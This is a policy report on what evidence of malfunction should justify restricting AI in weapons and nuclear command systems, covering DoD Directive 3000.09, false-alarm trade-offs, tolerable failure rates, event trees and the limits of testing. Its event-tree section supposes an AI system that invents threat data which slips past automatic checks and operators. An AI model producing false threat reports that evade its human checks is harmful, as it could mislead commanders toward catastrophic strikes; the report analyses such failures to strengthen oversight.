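# What evidence of malfunction should justify restricting AI in weapons and nuclear command systems

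## Where AI is used in weapons and nuclear command, and what counts as a malfunction

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects, sort intelligence, propose plans and steer machines. Programmers now build most of it with machine learning. Instead of writing out every rule, they have a computer adjust a large set of internal numbers until the program picks up the patterns in its training data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, stresses two features of this method that affect how failures can be judged. People generally cannot make sense of the internal numbers, so an investigator may be unable to work out how an input led to an output. The method is also statistical, so it finds correlations and cannot, without other techniques, explain why a conclusion holds.

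AI adoption is moving quickly, at least in the United States. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By December, an internal Pentagon memo had set deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

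### The kinds of system

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon for use in international talks. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds, tracks and ranks them first. The operator must select particular targets, such as one formation of tanks, and not just a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model.

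The directive explicitly allows supervised weapons to defend ships and bases by selecting and engaging incoming missiles on their own when there are too many, or they arrive too fast, for a crew to handle one by one. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts such weapons from special review as long as they target equipment and not people. Three senior officials must approve most other autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

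The directive is looser than many people assume. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which Human Rights Watch (2023) describes as an active user of armed drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Department of War's index, *DoW Issuances*, which records changes up to 10 June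 2026, lists the January 2023 text quoted here.

Decision-support systems leave the choice to a person but shape what that person sees by proposing targets, assessments or courses of action. The Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so software that only informs people can fall outside its testing and review rules. CSIS argues that extending the directive to the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, would take a new definition.

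The third setting is nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) lists its five functions in US doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply AI to intelligence. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications.

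AI could be used at many points in nuclear command. It could combine data from the sensors that watch for an incoming attack. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present the information. In intelligence analysis, AI could summarise what an adversary is doing, and in planning it could work out a cruise missile's flight path or draw up options for commanders. In communications, Scharre and Depp mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of the nuclear network, though they judge that nuclear uses of AI take "a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to entrust the launch decision to a computer.

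It is hard to establish from public sources how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command systems. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way. The situation may have changed during that year, or the two sources may define integration differently.

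Public commitments focus on the final decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* collects statements in which the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decision to begin or end nuclear use, or to carrying out that decision. Britain promises human political control of its weapons at all times, and France has joined a pledge close to the American one. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent spoke of "major military actions" and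 did not name nuclear weapons. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs at a White House summit two months earlier.

These pledges leave a wide gap. Suppose software handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, and a president then says yes or no. A human is in the loop but, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* observes, has nothing to go on except what the software supplied. It is also unclear whether "the loop" includes early-warning assessment. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, sees the greatest danger here. AI may do more harm by speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe than by having authority over the weapons.

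### What counts as a malfunction

In this report, a system malfunctions when it does something other than what its designers and commanders intended. This is close to what Directive 3000.09 calls a "failure", which includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The causes of failure it lists include malfunction, in a narrower sense, along with human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

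In a hypothetical case, a drone's software labels a farmer's lorry as a missile launcher, and a strike follows. A mistaken strike like this can have very different causes.

A drone may misidentify a lorry because a component is faulty. A cracked lens, for example, smears the image before it reaches software that would have identified the lorry correctly with a sound camera. The model may also be wrong when every part works, the picture is clear, and the training data included lorries of this type, as happens with a small share of such pictures. An engineer who takes that drone apart will find nothing broken, but testers can estimate how often the error occurs by showing the model many similar pictures.

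That estimate stops being useful once conditions change. If the model learned from summer photographs and the lorry stands in snow under a tarpaulin, the system is operating outside the conditions its training covered, and an error rate from summer trials is a poor guide to its performance. An adversary can cause the same problem deliberately by disguising the lorry as a decoy, sending false signals or tampering with the supply chain. Even a well-measured error rate is then misleading, because an enemy who finds a trick that works will repeat it.

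The person and the machine can also fail together. For example, the model might rate the lorry as 55 per cent likely to be a launcher, but the screen shows only a red box without the number, and an operator with forty boxes to clear approves it in a few seconds. The software's output included the uncertainty, and the operator followed the procedure. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this kind of failure more likely. Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short and the information is ambiguous.

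Real events will often belong under two of these headings, but sorting them is still useful because each cause supports a different guess about what happens next. One cracked lens is little evidence about the rest of the fleet, while a flaw in the model is present in every drone that runs it. Errors can also spread between systems. The false launcher could enter a shared map, where a second program counts it as part of a build-up and a third treats the build-up as preparation for an attack. Shanahan worries about this sort of cascade in nuclear command, particularly where leaders do not know that AI shaped the information they see.

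Some harms fall outside the definition, so even a complete record of malfunctions would omit them. A strike that a commander intended and the weapon carried out correctly is not a malfunction, even if it was unlawful or unwise. AI that reliably finds missile submarines would also be working as designed, but it could make nuclear war more likely, because these submarines deter attack by being able to survive one and retaliate.

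### False alarms and missed detections

A detection system can make two kinds of error. It can report an attack or target that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed detection). Detection software typically scores each object and flags those that score above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces the share of harmless objects flagged and increases the share of real targets missed, though either share may stay the same.

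In a hypothetical example, a drone surveys 100 launchers and 900 lorries. With the cut-off at 50 out of 100, the software flags 90 launchers and 90 lorries. With the cut-off raised to 80, the same software flags only 9 lorries but misses 40 launchers. At 30, it misses only one launcher but flags 360 lorries.

At the middle setting, half of the flags are wrong, even though the software misjudges only one lorry in ten. The share of false flags rises as launchers become rarer. With one launcher among 1,000 vehicles, the same software would raise about 100 false flags and at most one correct one. Nuclear warning is the extreme case, because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place and every alarm of one has therefore been false.

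Better sensors or a better model can reduce both false alarms and missed detections by widening the gap between the scores for launchers and lorries. Adding a second sensor can reduce one error but increase the other. If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time and miss 10 per cent of real targets, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 1 per cent but raises missed detections to 19 per cent. If an alarm from either sensor is enough, false alarms rise to 19 per cent and missed detections fall to 1 per cent. If one decoy can fool both sensors, they are not independent, and requiring agreement reduces false alarms by less.

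Where to set the cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, which in the nuclear case depends on the state's nuclear forces. A state that plans to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, does so because it fears losing its own missiles in their silos. For that state, a missed detection could mean losing the silo force, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a state without vulnerable silo missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, which lowers the risk from a false warning. Such a state could also accept the extra missed detections that come with a higher cut-off. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little without the missed-detection rate at the same setting, because a developer can often halve false alarms in an afternoon by raising the cut-off.

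### Restrictions and the burden of proof

A restriction is any limit on use, and there are many options between permission and prohibition. The table lists restrictions roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Restriction | What changes | Existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | The system stays in use while testers run further trials | The U.S. Department of Defense requires monitoring for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests |
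| Disclosure | Users learn where AI shaped an assessment | Shanahan would require this for generative AI in work that supports nuclear options |
| Narrower use | The system works only in certain places, at certain times or against certain targets | US weapons must keep to the area and time their commanders intended, or stop or ask the operator |
| Operator selects each target | An autonomous weapon runs only in semi-autonomous mode | Directive 3000.09 defines both modes |
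| Temporary halt | Commanders switch the system off until someone finds and fixes the cause | US principles require that operators can deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways |
| Ban on one function | AI may do other work but not this | A Senate committee's draft would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reports |
| Ban on a class of weapon | No one may build or use it | Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others |

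People disagree about which of these to apply, and when, largely because they disagree about who has to prove what. Some want proof of danger before any limit. They argue that restrictions can also harm people, such as the crew of a ship whose defences fire too late, and that a rival may not adopt the same limits. The Senate committee that wrote the launch ban also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The difficulty with waiting for proof is that a rare failure may leave no record until it causes the first disaster.

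Others want proof of safety before use. Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. He also says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. If he is right, nobody can yet supply that proof, so requiring it amounts to a ban on the most sensitive uses. Directive 3000.09 takes a similar but milder approach. It requires "sufficient confidence" from testing before a weapon enters service and refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It does not define an acceptable level or specify whether it should be a number, such as a cap on the yearly chance of an unintended launch.

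A third group holds that certain uses of AI are wrong no matter how reliable the system is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues, for example, that decisions about nuclear use call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people without a real horror of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. The article leaves open whether computers might one day show such traits. People who hold the view without that reservation would object to these uses whatever the system's test record.

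Many people hold more than one of these positions, depending on the use. Shanahan, for example, sees clear value and little risk in AI for warhead design and safety, wants detailed studies of AI that supplies intelligence for nuclear decisions, and would keep launch decisions with humans in any case.

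## Deciding how rare failure must be

A tolerable failure rate is the highest frequency of a given failure that a decision-maker will accept. Stating one requires naming the failure and choosing a unit to count it against, such as years, weapons, engagements or accidents. The unit can matter more than the number. In the late 1960s the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of detonating by accident each year, the chance of at least one detonation was about 3 per cent a year. If the one-in-a-million chance instead covered a weapon's whole life of, say, thirty years, the chance of at least one detonation was about 0.1 per cent a year. Agencies of the time often did not state the unit, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an account of weapon safety by Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories.

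A government can set the acceptable failure rate in four main ways. It can fix an absolute limit, require a system to do no worse than the people or machines it replaces, require every safety improvement that is worth its cost, or refuse to accept any failure.

### An absolute limit

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose an absolute limit on risk in nuclear command. They start from the broad goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use, which states would turn into measurable objectives, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The limit would cover the whole system of AI, older software and people. Each state could choose how to meet it, but would have to change the system if it could not. Saltini and Pan think promises of human control give a false sense of security. They would apply the limit to each nuclear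 state separately, so nine states that only just met the example figure would together run a risk of about 1 in 1.1 million per year.

Three older American limits help to show what such a number can do.

| Limit | Failure it covers | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor guideline, 1986 | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Walske criterion for normal conditions, 1968 | A nuclear detonation caused by faulty weapon components | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
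| Walske criterion for accidents, 1968 | The same, in a fire, crash or other abnormal condition | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident |
| Saltini and Pan's proposal, 2024 | An accidental nuclear launch | 1 in 10,000,000 per year |

Saltini and Pan take the reactor guideline as their model, but its history, in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, is less encouraging than they suggest. The commission began by setting health targets for people living near a reactor. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of prompt death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying from cancer. The one-in-a-million guideline was meant to serve these targets, but nobody had defined a "large release". After years of work, the commission's staff found that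 any definition, paired with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health targets. The commission stopped trying to define the term in June 1993.

Its staff worked with two intermediate targets instead. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and if it does, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten. In 1990 the commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and it used its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. It has since moved closer to what Saltini and Pan have in mind. A rule of March 2026 makes calculated risk central to the licensing of some advanced reactors, although operators need not continuously demonstrate that they meet the risk objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The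 precedent therefore supports using a launch limit to test a state's rules more than using one to pass or fail a particular piece of software. A launch limit would also need to define "accidental", which in Saltini and Pan's own example seems to include a launch that leaders order deliberately because of a false alarm.

The Walske criteria exclude that case. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set them out in a letter of 14 March 1968, after two bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain and Greenland. They cover only component malfunctions before the weapon receives its first arming signal (wording reproduced in Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*), so a warhead could satisfy both criteria and still be fired at a city on a false warning.

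The criterion for normal conditions allows about the same frequency of failure as Saltini and Pan's proposal. If an arsenal of 3,000 warheads with thirty-year lives only just met it, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000,000, exactly their figure. The accident criterion is looser because it sets no limit on the number of accidents. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, or about three a year. At a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per accident, three accidents a year would add 3 in 1,000,000 to the yearly risk.

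An absolute limit is attractive because it applies equally to every state and technology and lets engineers judge when they have done enough, but someone has to pick the number. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It arrived at limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Few people would now accept an accidental atomic explosion every 125 years on the grounds that earthquakes are also common. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, held that the risk people accept cannot be separated from how they perceive it.

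A limit also does little if nothing happens when a system fails to meet it. Sandia's safety engineers soon concluded that they could not tell whether existing weapons met the Walske criteria, since too few had been through accidents. They developed a safer design, but by 1990 only half the stockpile had it. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that most weapons still in service at the time would need modification to meet modern criteria, and that the data for a credible analysis of some of them did not exist.

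### Why safeguards that fail together matter most

Saltini and Pan would use event trees to check a system against their limit. An event tree starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard, which either stops the fault or lets it through. In their example, an AI system invents threat data. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original sensor readings. If neither happens, the false threat moves up the chain of command and someone bases a strike recommendation on it.

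They give no numbers for this tree, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the software produces 10 false threat reports a year. Automatic checks let through 1 in 100 of them, operators let through 1 in 100 of those that reach them, and commanders act on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The expected number of accidental launches is

10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per year.

That is ten times the proposed limit for all kinds of fault combined, and it comes from only one kind.

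The calculation also assumes that operators catch the reports the automatic checks missed as often as they catch any others. If they miss half of those reports, the result rises to 5 in 100,000 per year. The last row of the table assumes that commanders, who see the same misleading picture, act on one in ten of the reports that reach them.

| Case | Automatic checks let through | Operators let through | Commanders act on | Launches per year | Multiple of the limit |
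|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail independently | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Operators miss half of what the checks miss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 500 |
| Commanders are often fooled too | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 5 in 1,000 | 50,000 |

The operators in the second row may be no worse at their job, and might still catch 99 in 100 false reports chosen at random. But the tree requires their miss rate on false reports that have already passed the checks, and there are good reasons to expect that rate to be high. The checks remove the obvious errors, so the remaining reports look most like real attacks. Operators may also be reading a summary written by the software that made the mistake. In a crisis, everyone is short of time at once and half expects an attack. Automation bias can further raise the miss rate. The Federation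 of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that excessive deference can reduce a human decision-maker to watching the software decide.

It would be hard to make up for this with better software alone. To meet the limit in the second row, the developer would have to cut false reports from 10 a year to one every 50 years. Giving the operators an independent source of information could reduce the risk 50-fold with no change in the software's error rate.

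Hardware safeguards can also fail together. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Weaver writes that one of them had four safety mechanisms, and that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three. A single switch prevented the detonation. Multiplying the four mechanisms' separate failure rates beforehand would have given a misleadingly tiny probability of detonation, because one event defeated three of them.

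Sandia's later designs nest several barriers. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail only once in a million, provided no single cause can defeat both. Wolfgang notes that engineers could hardly verify a single one-in-a-million barrier, because testing it would take more parts than they would ever make for the weapons. Weaver adds that true independence gets harder to achieve as a system becomes more complex. This is a concern for nuclear command, where a single model could feed several safeguards.

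Saltini and Pan concede that event trees deal badly with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and they would keep layers of backup whatever the calculation showed. The reactor industry has had the same trouble. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the industry's risk studies assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed. Saltini and Pan also allow that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think trying to quantify it would be worthwhile anyway, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

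That is a good reason for a government to build the tree, since it would have to ask which safeguards share a weakness, but a weaker reason to put the number in a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that no agreement limiting AI in nuclear command could be verified, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs. To check another state's failure probability, inspectors would also need to know how its operators behave late at night.

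### Comparison with people and older systems

The second approach requires a new system to do no worse than whatever it replaces. This avoids holding software to a standard that no crew has ever met, and it works best where failures are common enough to count. Testers can show the same thousand vehicles to the software and to experienced operators and compare their error counts.

However, the comparison has to cover the whole operation. Suppose crews misidentify 2 vehicles in 100 and software misidentifies 1. If the software lets a force strike three times as many vehicles, mistaken strikes rise by half even though the error rate has halved. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. A fair comparison would also test people without the software under those conditions. Errors may also be distributed differently,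 since one operator may catch what another misses, while copies of a model share the same flaws.

No accidental nuclear launch has ever happened, so there is no baseline rate to measure. Saltini and Pan's broad goal is in effect a comparative standard, so nobody knows whether it is stricter or looser than their numerical limit. If the present risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, AI that halved it would meet the goal but leave the risk at 500 times the limit. If the present risk is 1 in 100,000,000, AI could make it five times worse and still meet the limit.

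An average score may also hide people's ability to catch errors that an AI system would miss. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Recognising the error took someone who could look beyond the data, and a test that used only sensor data would not measure that ability.

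### As low as reasonably practicable

The third approach requires operators to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth. American regulators use the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" for a similar requirement. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed combining this approach with a fixed upper limit for each risk, which no plant could exceed, and a lower goal. Operators would have to make further improvements that cost up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million for each early death. The committee gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once.

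The same arithmetic can be applied to nuclear command. Suppose an accidental launch would start a war that killed 100 million people. At $5 million a life, cutting the yearly chance from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 would be worth up to $450 million a year, so even for nuclear war the test puts a limit on spending. Many people would reject this calculation, though, because it counts only deaths and not whatever else would be lost if a country or civilisation were destroyed.

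This approach can work without an estimate of the total risk. An operator's screen should show how confident the software is if adding the number takes almost no money or effort, even if nobody knows the chance of accidental war. The approach also gives developers a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met a fixed limit.

Used alone, however, the cost test sets no upper limit on risk. A dangerous system passes if making it safer is expensive enough, and the people who judge what is reasonable are often the people who would pay. By 1986 the advisory committee was itself worried that cost-benefit analysis would come to dominate safety decisions, and the commission left the cost test out of its final safety goals. The new advanced-reactor rule also omits the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", after the president ordered the commission to reconsider the principle.

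### Zero tolerance

Zero tolerance can mean that a single failure ends a system's use, or that the system may not perform a function at all.

A one-failure rule is easy to understand and doesn't depend on disputed estimates. But it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, unless near misses count as failures. If it applied to common errors, it would remove nearly everything, including human crews. It also gives people a strong motive to classify failures as something else.

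Banning AI from a function avoids these problems. If software has no part in transmitting launch orders, a fault in the software cannot corrupt one. American law already leans toward this approach. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites a 2024 statement of policy by Congress that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But a ban removes only one route to disaster. The false threat report in the event tree could still lead to disaster even if software had no part in transmitting launch orders.

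Nuclear engineers have never reduced the risk of failure to zero. A 1957 Sandia study made clear that weapons could not be completely safe and that any nuclear state was "playing percentages", a phrase Weaver repeats. Part of the reason is that a weapon must always work when ordered and never work otherwise, and these two requirements conflict. Each extra safety switch is one more part that can stop a legitimate launch. The US Army resisted new switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s for that reason. Warning systems involve a similar conflict, because the only certain way to prevent false alarms is to switch the alarm off.

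### How sure a decision-maker must be before restricting

A tolerable rate defines how much failure is too much. Decision-makers also need a standard of proof, which is how sure they must be that a system exceeds that rate before they restrict it. That standard follows from the consequences of being wrong.

Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the system fails too often. Restricting a system that was good enough costs C_r. Continuing to use one that fails too often costs C_f. Each cost is the loss compared with having made the other choice. Restriction is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C_r. The expected cost of continuing wrongly is p × C_f. Restriction is the better choice when

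p × C_f > (1 − p) × C_r,

which rearranges to

p > C_r / (C_r + C_f).

If wrongly continuing to use the system and wrongly restricting it would be equally harmful, the decision-maker should restrict it once excessive failure is more likely than not. If wrongly continuing would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly restricting, a probability above 1 per cent is enough. If wrongly restricting would do three times as much harm as wrongly continuing, the probability must exceed 75 per cent.

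The probability that the system has the failure rate officials fear, p, is easily confused with that rate. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that their operators miss half of what the automatic checks miss, in which case the system would cause 5 accidental launches in 100,000 years. Then p is 5 per cent, and the failure rate they fear is 5 in 100,000 a year.

C_f depends on both that rate and the harm from each failure. If an accidental launch would kill 100 million people, a rate of 5 in 100,000 means 5,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that switching the software off would do harm equivalent to 50 expected deaths a year, whether or not the software was faulty. Then C_r is 50 and C_f is 4,950, because switching off a faulty system prevents 5,000 expected deaths but does harm equivalent to 50. The standard of proof is therefore 1 per cent, and officials who think there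 is a 5 per cent chance that the software is faulty should switch it off.

### When the restriction itself adds risk

The main objection is that a restriction can make disaster more likely. Suppose that without the software, warnings arrive later and tired analysts make more mistakes, raising the yearly chance of the same war by 1 in 100,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. C_r rises to 1,050, and C_f falls to 3,950 because the old method would add the same risk even if the software were faulty. The standard of proof rises to 21 per cent, so officials who see a 5 per cent chance of a fault should leave the software running. If the restriction instead added a risk of 5 in 100,000, it would be at least as dangerous as the suspected fault. No evidence of that fault could then justify it, and the officials would have to look for a different restriction.

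The size of these added risks is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that AI could process satellite and radar data fast enough to give leaders more time. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, sees some benefit to intelligence collection and situational awareness if states integrate AI cautiously. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* proposes using AI to help screen the people who handle nuclear weapons and control physical access to them. A ban on all AI in the nuclear enterprise would rule out these uses too. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* goes further and favours new designs over like-for-like replacement of Cold War systems. These are reasons to think C_r is above zero, but they do not show how large it is.

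An adversary's advantage is even harder to estimate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems make nuclear threats more credible or effective. A state that gave up such a system might therefore lose bargaining power, which would raise C_r. The paper also notes that automated threats can alarm other countries and increase support for military spending there, so giving up the system could instead lower C_r.

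If officials can assert any value of C_r, they can defeat any restriction, so claims about what a rival would gain need as much evidence as claims of malfunction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that, in AI policy generally, talk of an arms race has already lowered safety standards and replaced proper risk limits. Saltini and Pan expect competitive pressure to be strongest on states that feel they are behind, which may accept more risk to make decisions faster.

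Designers can reduce C_r before any dispute arises. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* rates an AI application as less risky if its users can carry on competently without it. A warning centre that keeps practising its older procedures loses little by switching the software off for a month, so it can do so on weaker evidence of malfunction. A centre that has let those procedures lapse may need strong evidence before switching it off.

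### Who has to prove what

The formula also clarifies the argument between people who want proof of danger before restricting a system and people who want proof of safety before using it. With a standard of 1 per cent, officials will restrict almost any untested system, because few people could be 99 per cent sure that it meets the limit on failures. The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to use it. With a standard of 75 per cent, an untested system will usually stay in service until someone shows that it is dangerous. Much of the disagreement over precaution is therefore about C_r and C_f, and about how much to trust a system with no record.

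Some proposals call for more caution than the formula does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets conservative limits wherever reliable estimates are missing. For AI that can copy itself, it recommends acting several stages before the dangerous point. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support for such a margin. Military spokesmen called an accidental nuclear explosion "essentially impossible", and because none had happened, they seemed to be right. But when Sandia's engineers heated and crushed real components, circuit boards melted and shorted, and switches closed that were supposed to block the firing signal. The people responsible for the weapons had been too confident, and a margin for error would have allowed for that.

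Allowing a margin against only one kind of error can be a mistake when both kinds are catastrophic, as they are for a state that plans to launch on warning. Caution could then mean guarding against either error, so officials have to estimate the harm from each, however roughly.

Another argument for placing the burden on the armed forces and their suppliers is that they hold the test results. An outsider cannot easily show that a classified warning system fails too often. If restrictions must wait until someone does, the system will probably stay in use even if it is unsafe.

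## Working out what testing can show

A short calculation links the number of trials and failures in a test to a tolerable failure rate over years of use. It works well for fairly common failures, but not for the very rare ones that matter most in nuclear command.

### From a count to a failure rate

Let f be the chance that a weapon fails in any one trial, such as a practice engagement. If the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of another, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. A weapon with a 1 per cent chance of failing in each trial therefore has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 trials without a failure.

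Testers run this reasoning backwards. After a clean run, they look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time, and they treat anything higher as ruled out. That rate satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 300 test engagements without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This follows from the rule of three, which estimates the upper bound by dividing three by the number of failure-free trials. The 95 per cent means that testers who always use this method will set the bound too low no more than one time in twenty.

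| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 8,200 years |

If the weapon fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. For 300 trials, those bounds are about 1.6 and 2.1 per cent. Testers must fix the number of trials beforehand or follow a sequential stopping rule, because stopping whenever the record looks good will make the weapon seem more reliable than it is. They also have to count missed targets, since a weapon that never fires would pass a test that counted only hits on the wrong target.

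Test results can change the probability that officials compare with their standard of proof. For example, officials might think there is a 5 per cent chance that a targeting system fails on average once in 100 engagements, and a 95 per cent chance that it fails once in 10,000. After 300 trials without a failure, the probability of the higher failure rate falls from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If one of the 300 trials fails, it rises to about 21 per cent. Officials with a standard of proof of 1 per cent would restrict the system before testing, permit it after 300 clean trials and restrict it after a single failure. Officials with a standard of 75 per cent would permit it in all three cases.

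### Failure rates too low to test

Saltini and Pan's example limit for accidental nuclear launch is 1 in 10,000,000 per year. By the rule of three, showing that a command system meets this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

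Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bugs already found and fixed in six experimental programs to estimate how long each program would take to reach the target. Even if each kept improving at the same pace, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

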